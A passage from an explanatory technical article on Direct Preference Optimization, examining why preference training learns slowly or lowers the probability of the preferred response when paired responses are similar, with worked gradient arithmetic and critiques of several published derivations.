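# Why Direct Preference Optimization learns poorly from pairs of very similar responses

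## How DPO learns from a pair of responses

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response an annotator judged better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older technique that trains a model to give answers people prefer. DPO works less well when the two responses are nearly identical. The model may then learn the better response slowly, or even become less likely to produce it.

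The weakness matters in practice because developers still use DPO. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an open Swiss model family trained on example answers, then with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, and then with DPO. For the larger of the two models, which has 70 billion parameters, DPO is the last stage before release. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses reinforcement learning against a learned reward model instead of DPO, so that the model learns from its own newly generated responses rather than from a fixed set of pairs.

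### From tokens to preference pairs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and the part of the response written so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has probability 0.1.

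Such products become extremely small over hundreds of tokens, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. With natural logarithms, the three tokens contribute −0.69, −0.22 and −1.39, and the log-probability of the response is −2.30. A value closer to zero means a more probable response. Since every token adds its own term, small losses at many tokens can outweigh a gain at one.

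Developers normally put a model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before running DPO. SFT raises the log-probability of good example responses, token by token. Preference pairs add bad examples, which SFT doesn't use. In the procedure of Rafailov and colleagues, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt and people mark the better one. Lambert explains in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that a strong language model now often does the marking and other models often write the responses. The better response is called the preferred response, y_w (w for "winner"), and the other is the dispreferred response, y_l.

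DPO also compares the model being trained with a reference model, which is a frozen copy usually taken after SFT. A response's probability ratio is its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. This ratio is ρ_w for the preferred response and ρ_l for the dispreferred one. Both ratios equal 1 when training begins because the two models are identical.

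### The loss and its gradient

In standard RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, which assigns a score r to any response. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's average score, while a penalty keeps the model near the reference model. A number β sets the strength of that penalty. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train the language model without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

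Their derivation starts from a known result: the best possible model for this objective gives each response the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and Z is a sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z in practice. But one can turn the equation round and express the reward through the model:

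r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, according to which an annotator prefers y_w with probability σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)). Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because Z is the same for two responses to one prompt, it drops out of the difference. What remains, for a single pair, is the DPO loss:

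loss = −log σ( β (log ρ_w − log ρ_l) ).

The expression in the inner brackets, log ρ_w − log ρ_l, is the margin. Training can lower the loss on a given pair only by increasing the margin. The cancellation of Z reduces the computation DPO needs. It also makes the loss depend only on the difference between log ρ_w and log ρ_l, so if both drop by 5, the loss does not change.

To see how the parameters move, let g_w be the direction in parameter space that most raises the log-probability of the preferred response, and g_l the same for the dispreferred response. The gradient of the loss is then

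−β · σ(−β · margin) · (g_w − g_l),

and since training steps go against the gradient, the parameters move along g_w − g_l, towards y_w and away from y_l.

The factor β appears both in front of the sigmoid and inside it. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), for instance, sets β to 0.1. The sigmoid weight σ(−β · margin) measures how badly the model still orders the pair, relative to the reference model. With β = 0.1, the weight starts at 0.5, falls to 0.27 at a margin of 10, and reaches 0.05 at a margin of 30. This is a slow decline, because a margin of 10 already means that the odds between the two responses have shifted by a factor of about 22,000. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version of the loss without this weight could make the model's output degenerate.

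The remaining factor, g_w − g_l, sets the direction of the step and is the most important factor for similar pairs. The weight multiplies g_w and g_l equally, so it changes the size of the step but not the balance between the two responses. If g_w and g_l are nearly equal, most of both cancels in the subtraction.

### Three ways for the margin to grow

The margin can grow without the preferred response becoming more probable. Suppose the preferred response y_w and the dispreferred response y_l each start with probability 0.10, which leaves 0.80 for all other responses. Only very short responses have probabilities this high, but the arithmetic is the same for long ones. Each of the three changes below makes y_w four times as probable as y_l.

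| | y_w | y_l | All other responses | Margin | Loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.693 |
| y_w up, y_l down | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 1.39 | 0.626 |
| Both down | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.9375 | 1.39 | 0.626 |
| Both up | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.626 |

The loss is the same in the last three rows, although in one of them the model has become half as likely to give the preferred response. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) described these three cases in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* and looked for them in real training runs on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. On held-out examples, the log-probabilities of the two summaries tended to rise and fall together from step to step. Under DPO both drifted downwards, but the dispreferred summary's fell faster, so the margin grew as the loss requires.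 With some other margin-based losses, both log-probabilities ended higher.

The penalty for leaving the reference model does not necessarily prevent the joint fall. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the same DPO loss also follows from a weaker problem, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Minimising the loss therefore does not guarantee that the model stays near the reference model everywhere. They also describe the theory of the joint fall as still incomplete.

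Whether it is harmful for both responses' probabilities to rise or fall together depends on the data. A rise in both defeats the purpose of training if the dispreferred response is dangerous, and a fall in both is harmful if the preferred response is a correct proof or an expert demonstration. Yuan and colleagues add that when both responses come from a model still in training, the preferred one may be merely the less bad of the two, so it is unclear in general whether its probability should rise.

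### One word of difference

The explanation so far applies to any pair of responses, similar or not. To see what similarity adds, we can look at a pair that Yuan and colleagues built for an experiment on judging the sentiment of short messages. The prompt is "1 week to my Birthday!" The preferred response is "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement." The dispreferred response is the same except that "negative" replaces "positive".

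From this pair, the model should learn only to give more probability to "positive" and less to "negative" after "It has a". But the DPO loss contains only the log-probabilities of the two whole sentences, so g_w and g_l are sums over all the words of the preferred and dispreferred sentences, respectively. The words "It has a" follow the same text in both sentences, so their contributions to g_w − g_l cancel exactly. The words after the difference are also shared, but they follow slightly different text, so their contributions cancel only in part, and the remainder can work against the preferred sentence. When Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early and tiny language model, on several versions of this task, the preferred response gained probability only in the version where each response was a single word.

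Pal and colleagues had pointed out the pattern earlier in 2024, in the paper that proposed DPO-Positive, a modified loss. According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal's team observed that the log-probability of preferred responses fell during DPO when the edit distance within pairs was small. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The two sentences about the birthday message have an edit distance of one word.

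Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, credited that observation to Pal and colleagues and described the problem more broadly as a "hindrance" to the model's capacity to learn preferred responses. They added an argument from the derivatives of the loss, which they extend to similar responses in a single sentence beginning "informally". Model builders have since repeated the claim. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) says that the probability of preferred responses can fall when the responses in a pair differ little, and describes a preference dataset filtered for "an appropriate level of distinction" within pairs, but it includes no new measurement of the effect.

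### Slow learning, falling probability, and a third response

Pal and colleagues observed a fall in the probability of the preferred response, whereas Feng and colleagues described difficulty in learning it. Writers on DPO often confuse these two distinct problems with each other and with the question of which other responses gain probability.

In slow learning, the preferred response becomes more probable, but by less than it would if the other response were clearly different. In the table's example, the probability of y_w might rise from 0.10 to 0.11 instead of to 0.20. More training could in principle make up the difference.

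If the preferred response becomes less probable during training, its probability has moved in the wrong direction. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and defines it as training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the dataset. The same test applies to a single pair. A developer who checks only whether the model ranks y_w above y_l can miss it, since in the paper's experiments the preferred response often remained more probable than the other response even after its probability fell.

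The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so when y_w and y_l both lose probability, other responses must gain it. In the "both down" row of the table, the share of all other responses grows from 0.80 to almost 0.94. Razin and colleagues call this shift benign displacement if the responses that gain probability are as good as y_w, for example the same answer in slightly different words, and catastrophic displacement if they are much worse. In one of their examples, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes".

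Evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for the others. Measuring log π(y_w) can show that displacement took place, but not whether the probability moved to a harmless rewording or to a response with the opposite meaning. Slow learning does not imply that log π(y_w) fell or that harmful responses became more likely.

### What "similar" can mean

The claim that similar pairs cause trouble also needs a definition of similarity, and the literature uses at least three.

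Edit distance measures how similar the text of two responses is, regardless of meaning. For example, "positive" is one word substitution away from both "negative" and "favourable".

Two responses can be close in probability, meaning the model is about equally likely to generate either one. The two responses in the table start out this way, at 0.10 each. This doesn't mean their wording is similar, since a poem and a recipe could have the same log-probability.

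Two responses can also be close in the model's representations. A model turns the text so far into a hidden embedding, a long vector of numbers from which it predicts the next token, and two responses are close when their hidden embeddings point in similar directions. Two refusals of the same dangerous request may share few words and still have similar embeddings. On UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, Razin and colleagues found that their CHES score, which is computed from hidden embeddings, predicted which pairs would lower the probability of the preferred response, while edit distance did not.

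To a first approximation, the effect of a single training step depends on the lengths of g_w and g_l and on their inner product g_w·g_l, which measures how far raising one response's log-probability also raises the other's. Any of these kinds of closeness matters only so far as it affects those quantities. Equal probability alone doesn't determine any of them, since two equally likely responses can have unrelated gradients. This matters for the argument of Feng and colleagues, who write of responses that are "literally similar", meaning close in text, although the only variables in their equations are the two probability ratios.

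## The argument that the dispreferred response gets the larger gradient

Feng and colleagues argue mathematically that DPO might teach a model what to avoid better than what to write. They treat the two probability ratios, ρ_w and ρ_l, as the variables of the loss and compute how sensitive the loss is to each. Once training has opened a margin, the loss is more sensitive to ρ_l. The algebra is right, and later papers have built new training methods on it. But the asymmetry depends on the choice of variables, and it disappears when one computes how the model's parameters change.

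### The two derivatives

Writing out the sigmoid turns the DPO loss for one pair into

loss = log(1 + (ρ_l/ρ_w)^β).

A partial derivative measures how fast the loss changes when one variable changes slightly and the other stays fixed. For the two ratios, the derivatives are

∂loss/∂ρ_w = −(β/ρ_w) · ρ_l^β / (ρ_w^β + ρ_l^β),

∂loss/∂ρ_l = +(β/ρ_l) · ρ_l^β / (ρ_w^β + ρ_l^β).

The signs are as expected, since the loss falls when ρ_w rises or ρ_l falls. Apart from sign, the two expressions differ only in their first factor, so the magnitude of the first expression divided by that of the second is ρ_l/ρ_w.

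If β = 0.1 and training has brought ρ_w to 1.2 and ρ_l to 0.6, the derivatives of the loss with respect to ρ_w and ρ_l are about −0.040 and +0.080. A small change in ρ_l therefore affects the loss twice as much as an equally small change in ρ_w.

Feng and colleagues state that ρ_l/ρ_w is below 1 for any preference pair, because training tends to raise ρ_w above 1 and lower ρ_l below 1. This assumption is stronger than they need, since the ratio is below 1 whenever the margin is positive, even if both responses have lost probability. It also presupposes that the preferred response gains probability, which is the point in question. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The log-probability of preferred responses fell by 11.90 on average and that of dispreferred responses by 26.35. The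 margin therefore grew by more than 14, but a fall of 11.90 makes a response about 150,000 times less probable. An argument that assumes ρ_w > 1 might account for slow learning, but it cannot explain likelihood displacement.

### Reading the gradient field

Feng and colleagues plot the derivatives as a field of arrows, with ρ_w on the horizontal axis and ρ_l on the vertical. Each arrow points in the direction the loss falls fastest, and a longer arrow means a steeper fall. At the top left, where ρ_w is very small and ρ_l very large, the arrows point mainly towards higher ρ_w. At the top right, where both are large, the arrows are short, and the authors warn that training may be slow and may have trouble escaping saddle points (flat spots that are not minima). Along the bottom, where ρ_l is very small, the arrows point steeply downwards, so ρ_l shrinks while ρ_w hardly changes.

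They conclude that DPO soon concentrates on suppressing the dispreferred response. They also use the picture to explain why DPO works badly after poor supervised fine-tuning, suggesting that a poorly tuned model starts in an unfavourable region.

This second explanation does not fit the definition of the ratios. Every pair begins training at ρ_w = ρ_l = 1, however good or bad the fine-tuning was. Models can start in different regions only if the axes stand for raw probabilities, which they effectively do because the authors set both reference probabilities to 1 in the figure. They say this only stretches or compresses the picture, but stretching an axis changes which derivative is larger. The saddle points are also doubtful, because the surface has nearly flat regions but neither derivative is ever zero while both ratios are positive.

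### The same pair in other variables

When training begins, ρ_l/ρ_w is 1 and both derivatives have size β/2, which is 0.05 in the example. Since there is no asymmetry yet, the argument cannot explain anything that goes wrong in the first step.

Later in training, the result depends on how we measure the responses. Using log-probabilities instead of ratios multiplies each derivative by its own ratio, giving −0.040 × 1.2 = −0.048 and 0.080 × 0.6 = +0.048. These derivatives are equal and opposite at every stage of training because the loss depends only on the margin.

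Differentiating with respect to the raw probabilities gives yet another result. The derivative for the preferred response is π(y_l)/π(y_w) times as large in magnitude as the derivative for the dispreferred one. If the reference model gave y_w a probability of 0.01 and y_l a probability of 0.10, the current probabilities in our example are 0.012 and 0.06, so the preferred response's derivative is five times as large.

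| Variable | Derivative for y_w | Derivative for y_l | Size of the first divided by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio ρ | −0.040 | +0.080 | 0.5 |
| Log-probability | −0.048 | +0.048 | 1 |
| Probability π | −4.0 | +0.80 | 5 |

The dispreferred response can easily be the likelier one if it is shorter, since a response becomes less probable with every token. At an average probability of 0.5 per token, ten extra tokens make a response about a thousand times less likely. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, repeated the derivation of Feng and colleagues in raw probabilities and used it to explain why DPO tends to make models wordy. They argue that when the preferred response is longer, it is probably also less likely, so DPO pushes hard to raise its probability. *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision*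 (2024) overlooks this case. It claims that the bias towards the dispreferred response also holds for a loss without a reference model, but with that loss the bias exists only when the preferred response is already the likelier one.

The choice of variable even determines which response's ratio changes more. If we could adjust the two ratios directly, with a step equal to the derivative, ρ_w would rise by 0.04 and ρ_l would fall by 0.08. If we adjusted the two log-probabilities in the same way, each would move by 0.048, so ρ_w would rise by about 0.06 and ρ_l would fall by only about 0.03. A larger derivative with respect to a probability therefore doesn't mean that the probability changes faster, although Feng and colleagues read it that way.

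Unlike most others who build on the ratio, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) openly state in *AdaDPO* that DPO's gradients are balanced in log-probabilities and that the asymmetry arises only in probabilities or probability ratios. They still regard the asymmetry as a fault worth correcting because, they argue, it describes how fast the two probabilities change.

### How the parameters move

Training changes the ratios and probabilities only indirectly, by changing the model's parameters. The derivative with respect to each variable must therefore be multiplied by that variable's gradient with respect to the parameters. The gradient of ρ_w is ρ_w times the response gradient g_w, and this factor of ρ_w cancels the 1/ρ_w in the derivative. The same happens for ρ_l. The result is the usual gradient of the DPO loss, in which one coefficient multiplies the difference g_w − g_l. Starting from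 log-probabilities or raw probabilities gives the same expression. The two responses may still affect the parameters unequally if g_w and g_l differ in length, but the ratio ρ_l/ρ_w does not determine those lengths.

The parameter gradient can be written with each response's probability in the denominator. For the dispreferred response, the numerator is the gradient of π(y_l), which contains π(y_l) as a factor and so shrinks along with the denominator. Several papers overlook this cancellation. *InfoPO* (2025) writes the gradient in this form and argues that the dispreferred term becomes extremely large as π(y_l) approaches zero. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise warns of larger updates for responses that are already unlikely.

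Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, built a broader theory on the same limit. They worked in raw probabilities and showed that as π(y_l) goes to zero, the derivative for the dispreferred response goes to infinity while the one for the preferred response goes to zero. They use this to explain a steep drop in the probability of dispreferred responses, a loss of guidance towards preferred ones, and a drift of probability to responses outside the dataset. However, the size of the derivative depends heavily on the variable used. With β = 0.1, ρ_w = 1 and a margin of 30, the derivative with respect to ρ_l is about 50 billion, but with respect to the log-probability it is 0.005, a tenth of its initial size. In an appendix, Yan and colleagues compute the gradient with respect to the logits, the raw scores that a model turns into token probabilities. They find that the preferred and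 dispreferred gradients have the same scale, and they grant that DPO may not be numerically unstable for single tokens.

They also contrast DPO with training a separate reward model, where the derivatives for the two responses are equal and opposite. But the comparison takes derivatives with respect to reward scores for the reward model and with respect to probabilities for DPO. In DPO, β log ρ plays the role of the reward, and the derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to it are also equal and opposite.

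Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, come closer to describing an actual training step. They give every possible response its own logit and assume that the logits' gradients are about equal in length and nearly orthogonal. Under these assumptions, DPO raises the preferred logit and lowers the dispreferred one by the same amount. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the preferred response has probability 0.10 and the dispreferred one 0.02. The derivative with respect to raw probability is five times larger for the dispreferred response, but according to Ma, Shi and colleagues' formula for the resulting probabilities, the preferred response gains about four times as much probability as the dispreferred one loses.

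Ma and colleagues nevertheless call the imbalance the root cause of DPO's weaknesses. Their model also leaves out similar pairs, because it assumes that the gradients of the two responses are perpendicular. They defend this assumption by pointing out that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, but two sentences that differ in one word have related gradients.

### The informal step to similar responses

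Feng and colleagues remark informally that when the two responses are similar, the gradient for the dispreferred response would partly counteract the gradient for the preferred one and so weaken its optimisation.

This does not follow from the theorem. The two derivatives are taken with respect to separate variables, so they cannot cancel each other. Cancellation can occur only in the parameters that both responses share, and the theorem contains no parameters. Two pairs with the same ρ_w and ρ_l have the same derivatives, whether the responses differ in one word or in every word. If anything, similarity should weaken the asymmetry, because the probabilities of similar responses tend to rise and fall together, which keeps ρ_l/ρ_w closer to 1.

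A derivation that includes the parameters can support the conclusion. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) calculates how an update changes the probabilities of both responses and finds that it can lower the preferred response's probability when the responses are similar. That result depends on the gradient inner product, not on ρ_l/ρ_w.

Two parts of the original argument hold whichever variable one chooses. The first concerns the weight σ(−β · margin). If the margin reaches 30 only because the dispreferred response has become much less likely, the weight shrinks to a tenth, and the push towards the preferred response shrinks with it, even though that response has become no more likely. DPO can therefore almost stop training the model towards the preferred response once the model has learned to avoid the dispreferred one.

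The other part of the argument is that log ρ_l can fall without limit, while ρ_w cannot exceed 1 divided by the reference probability of y_w, because a probability cannot exceed 1. A preferred response that starts at probability 0.8 can therefore add at most 0.22 to the margin. Most long responses start far from this limit. For example, one with a log-probability of −200 can gain up to 200. Both parts of the argument apply to dissimilar pairs as much as to similar ones.

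### Experiments that build on the ratio

Feng and colleagues left experiments to future work. The experiments that followed compare training methods or data sources rather than similar and dissimilar pairs, so they bear on the general claim about suppression but only indirectly on the effect of similarity.

Yan and colleagues began with a toy model, a small network that chooses among ten responses to four prompts. Four of the responses appear as preferred, four as dispreferred, and two never appear in the data. Over 500 passes through the data, the preferred responses first gained probability and later lost some of it, while the two unseen responses gained. They also plotted the derivatives during training for both this network and a real language model, and the derivative for dispreferred responses grew much larger. This is weak support for the theory, since the formula divides by π(y_l),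 so the derivative can grow simply because that probability falls.

Their measurements of log-probability are more informative. They trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The preferred solutions came from either the 33-billion-parameter model or the dataset, and the dispreferred ones came from either the same model or another model, Qwen. The table shows how much the average log-probability per token changed after DPO, calculated from their before-and-after figures.

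| Preferred from / dispreferred from | 13B: y_w | 13B: y_l | 33B: y_w | 33B: y_l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan / Baichuan | −0.050 | −0.059 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Dataset / Baichuan | +0.051 | −0.306 | +0.158 | −0.073 |
| Baichuan / Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| Dataset / Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | +0.057 | −0.078 |

In seven of the eight runs, the log-probability of the dispreferred response changed more than that of the preferred one, as Feng and colleagues would expect. But the loss has equal and opposite derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities, so the difference must come from how the model's parameters link the responses. In the dataset/Baichuan row, the model assigned the preferred solution a much lower probability per token than the dispreferred one. The raw-probability formula would then predict a larger change for the preferred response, which occurred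 in the larger model but not in the smaller one.

The preferred response lost probability only in the first row, where one model had written both solutions. Such solutions may well resemble each other more than solutions from different sources, although Yan and colleagues did not measure this. This drop in probability did no visible harm. For the larger model, the share of fully correct answers on held-out problems rose from 25.7% to 29.9%, more than with any other source of pairs. Their remedy, a smaller β for the dispreferred response, raised the share only to 30.1%, or about four more problems out of 2,000.

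*SGDPO* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) aims to raise the ratio itself. It compares the whole preferred response with a random selection of tokens from the dispreferred one, and the whole dispreferred response with a selection from the preferred one. A selection of tokens has usually lost less probability than the whole dispreferred response, so the measured gap between the two responses is smaller and the derivative for ρ_w stays larger than under DPO. The method addresses the shrinking weight, which is the sounder part of the theory.

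They tested two versions each of Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2 7B on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions with answers scored from 1 to 10. SGDPO beat DPO in all four cases. The largest gain, from 6.85 to 7.48, came after they tuned the sizes of the selections. The method still scored 3% above DPO in the setting that shortens the responses least, so some of the improvement may come from something other than the shortening.

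The DPO runs in the same paper also show a limit of the theory. The log-ratio of preferred responses rose and then dropped on one Llama model, but declined throughout on one Qwen model. Zhu and colleagues used the same preference data for both, and the formula ρ_l/ρ_w is the same for every model, so the difference must come from the models.

Chen and colleagues corrected the ratio more directly. Their method, AdaDPO, multiplies β for the preferred response by ρ_w/ρ_l, treated as a constant during each step, which makes the derivatives with respect to ρ_w and ρ_l equal in size. They calculate the factor per token and cap it at 2. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with 16 combinations of learning rate and β, and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 requests. After correction for length, AdaDPO had a higher win rate than DPO in 13 of the 16 combinations.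 AdaDPO's best win rate was 48.3% and DPO's was 46.4%, a gap of about one standard error. On two other benchmarks they found no meaningful difference.

In log-probabilities, AdaDPO is the unbalanced method, because it gives the preferred response extra weight. That weight could explain its gains even if the original imbalance did no harm. A result from Ma and colleagues supports this possibility. On a synthetic task with 20 prompts and 20 responses, their best method evened out the derivatives in both directions, lowering the preferred response's weight whenever that response was less likely than the dispreferred one. On a real safety dataset, the same method trained unstably and did slightly worse than DPO, while a version that could only raise the preferred response's weight did better.

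## What one training step does when two responses share parameters

A DPO step on one pair moves the parameters along g_w − g_l. Both responses depend on the same parameters, so pushing away from y_l also changes the probability of y_w, and pushing towards y_w also changes the probability of y_l. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement, and they derived a test for whether the preferred response gains or loses probability in a given step. The outcome depends on the lengths of the two gradients as well as on how closely their directions agree, so a model can learn slowly from a very similar pair without any likelihood displacement.

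### The two equations

Let η be the learning rate, the number that sets the size of each training step. Multiplying the gradient of the DPO loss by −η gives the change in the parameters,

Δθ = C (g_w − g_l), with C = η · β · σ(−β · margin).

C is positive and the same for both responses. For a small step, the change in a response's log-probability is roughly the inner product of that response's gradient with Δθ. This is a first-order approximation, which ignores any curvature over the length of the step. Applying it to each response gives

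Δ log π(y_w) ≈ C (|g_w|² − g_w·g_l),

Δ log π(y_l) ≈ C (g_w·g_l − |g_l|²).

The squared length of g_w, |g_w|², represents what y_w gains from the push towards itself, and the inner product g_w·g_l represents what it loses from the push away from y_l. For the dispreferred response, y_l, |g_l|² is the direct loss and g_w·g_l is the gain from training towards y_w. If the inner product is zero, neither push affects the other response.

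Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in the margin, C|g_w − g_l|². A squared length cannot be negative, so a small enough step on one pair never reduces that pair's margin. The preferred response therefore cannot become less likely while the dispreferred one becomes more likely. Yuan and colleagues show how the inner product determines which of the three remaining cases occurs.

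| Size of g_w·g_l | Preferred response | Dispreferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared lengths | Rises | Falls |
| Above the squared length of g_w, below that of g_l | Falls | Falls further |
| Above the squared length of g_l, below that of g_w | Rises further | Rises |

The inner product can't exceed both squared lengths, because it is at most the product of the two lengths.

### When learning slows and when it reverses

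The examples below show how much the outcome depends on the lengths of the two gradients. The cosine of the angle between the gradients is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

| Squared length of g_w | Squared length of g_l | g_w·g_l | Cosine | Δ log π(y_w) | Δ log π(y_l) | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
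| 1 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.33 | +0.6C | −1.1C | +1.7C |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.90 | −0.1C | −0.4C | +0.3C |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | +0.05C | −0.05C | +0.1C |

In the last row, where the gradients have the highest cosine, the log-probability of the preferred response still rises, but by only a twentieth of the 1C it would gain if the gradients were perpendicular. When the two gradients have equal length, the change in log π(y_w) is C|g_w|² multiplied by one minus their cosine. This is never negative, so similarity alone slows learning but does not reverse it.

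The preferred response's probability falls only if the cosine between g_w and g_l exceeds |g_w|/|g_l|, which is possible only when g_l is longer than g_w. If g_l is 10% longer, the cosine has to be above 0.91. If it is twice as long, the cosine only has to be above 0.5, so the two responses need not be especially similar.

More training can make up for the slow pace in the last row, where the log-probability of y_w rises by half of every increase in the margin, as it would with perpendicular gradients of equal length. In the middle row, more training does damage because y_w loses a third of a unit of log-probability for every unit the margin gains. If the gradients kept the same lengths and angle, reaching a margin of 10 would make the preferred response about 28 times less probable.

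The fall in log π(y_w) at each step is small when g_w and g_l are nearly identical, because the change can't be larger than C|g_w||g_w − g_l|. But the margin also grows slowly for such a pair, so the sigmoid weight stays close to its initial value of 0.5 and log π(y_w) can keep falling by small amounts for many steps.

These equations describe plain gradient descent. Developers usually train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. If every pair in a dataset produced small gradients, Adam would enlarge the steps and offset much of the slowdown. In a mixed dataset, the dissimilar pairs largely determine this divisor, so the similar pairs still contribute little.

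### Which response loses more

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derived the corresponding equations for probabilities instead of log-probabilities:

Δπ(y_w) ≈ C · π(y_w) · (|g_w|² − g_w·g_l),

Δπ(y_l) ≈ C · π(y_l) · (g_w·g_l − |g_l|²).

Each change now contains the response's own probability as a factor. This factor affects which response changes more, but because it is positive, it doesn't affect whether either one rises or falls. Two remarks in the paper contradict each other about which response changes more. According to the first, when the responses are similar, the preferred one loses more probability than the dispreferred one. According to the second, whenever the preferred response loses probability, the dispreferred one loses more.

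Only the later remark can be right about log-probabilities, because a step on a single pair cannot reduce the margin. But either response can lose more probability. In the middle row of the table above, the log-probabilities of y_w and y_l fall by 0.1C and 0.4C. If y_w has probability 0.10 and y_l has probability 0.01, y_w loses 0.010C of probability and y_l loses only 0.004C. With these gradients, y_w loses more probability whenever it is more than four times as likely as y_l.

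Jian and colleagues tried to prove that the difference Δπ(y_w) − Δπ(y_l) is never negative, but the example above is a counterexample. Their proof goes wrong when it replaces the sum π(y_w) + π(y_l) with a smaller quantity, 2√(π(y_w)π(y_l)), in a term that it subtracts. If g_w·g_l is positive, this makes the result larger, so their formula gives an upper bound on the difference, whereas the proof needs a lower bound. The proof works if the two responses are equally probable or if g_w·g_l is zero or negative, but for similar pairs the important case is a positive g_w·g_l.

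They also plot the logarithm of Δπ(y_w)/Δπ(y_l) during a training run and interpret positive values as support for the result. A positive value means the ratio is above 1, but if both changes are negative, this means the preferred response lost more probability. If the probability of y_w rises while that of y_l falls, the ratio is negative and has no real logarithm.

Another result in the paper is sound and agrees with Yuan and colleagues. If g_w is longer than g_l, a small step always raises the probability of y_w, however similar the responses are. If g_l is longer, the step always lowers the probability of y_l but may also lower that of y_w.

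### Why the dispreferred gradient tends to grow

Two nearly identical responses usually start with gradients of similar length, so g_l must grow relative to g_w before the preferred response can become less likely. The softmax, the function that turns a model's logits into token probabilities, partly explains how this happens. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) gives the gradient of the DPO loss for each logit. Apart from a factor shared by all tokens in the pair, the push on a token in the response is 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. The push on every other token in the vocabulary is minus that token's probability.

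The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. It is 0.1 when p is 0.9, 0.9 when p is 0.1, and 0.999 when p is 0.001. The length of the gradient over all the logits is between 1 − p and about 1.41 times that amount. As DPO makes the tokens of y_l less likely, their gradients get longer, but the length soon levels off. It grows much less than the derivative with respect to ρ_l.

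By the same formula, g_w shortens as training makes the preferred response more likely. Suppose the cosine stays at 0.9 and both gradients begin with length 1. The preferred response at first gains 0.1C per step. If its gradient later shrinks to 0.95 and the other grows to 1.15, the preferred response loses about 0.08C per step, and DPO begins to undo its earlier progress. Once y_w becomes less likely, its gradient starts to lengthen again, which works against a further fall.

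The length of g_l also depends on how strongly each parameter affects the logits, so a less likely response doesn't always have a longer gradient. Yuan and colleagues point out that when the two responses have very different numbers of tokens, one gradient can be much longer than the other. In their experiments, g_l was often the longer one.

Jian and colleagues observed such a reversal when they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model. The log-probability of the preferred responses rose slowly and then declined, while the log-probability of the dispreferred responses fell throughout. They also tracked |g_w|² − g_w·g_l, which began positive and turned negative. This supports the equation more directly than the log-probabilities do because, according to the equation, the sign of this quantity determines whether the preferred log-probability rises or falls.

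*ACPO* (2026) describes a similar rise and fall in the implicit reward, β log ρ, for a model that processes both images and text. Under DPO, the reward of preferred responses rose briefly and then dropped to about +2, while that of dispreferred responses fell to about −25. *ACPO* calls this likelihood displacement. But a positive reward means that the preferred responses were still more probable than under the reference model, so they had lost only part of their earlier gain.

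Some dispreferred responses are already very unlikely before DPO begins. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) calls them easy negatives and argues that DPO's sigmoid weight often fails to shrink their gradients enough. One reason is that the weight starts at 0.5 for every pair, even if the reference model assigns y_l almost no probability.

### Equal probability does not align the gradients

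For responses of a single token, Yuan and colleagues calculate the gradients of two equally likely responses exactly. They use a model in which only the last layer learns and assume that it spreads its probability evenly over M tokens, two of which are y_w and y_l. If h is the hidden embedding after the prompt, then

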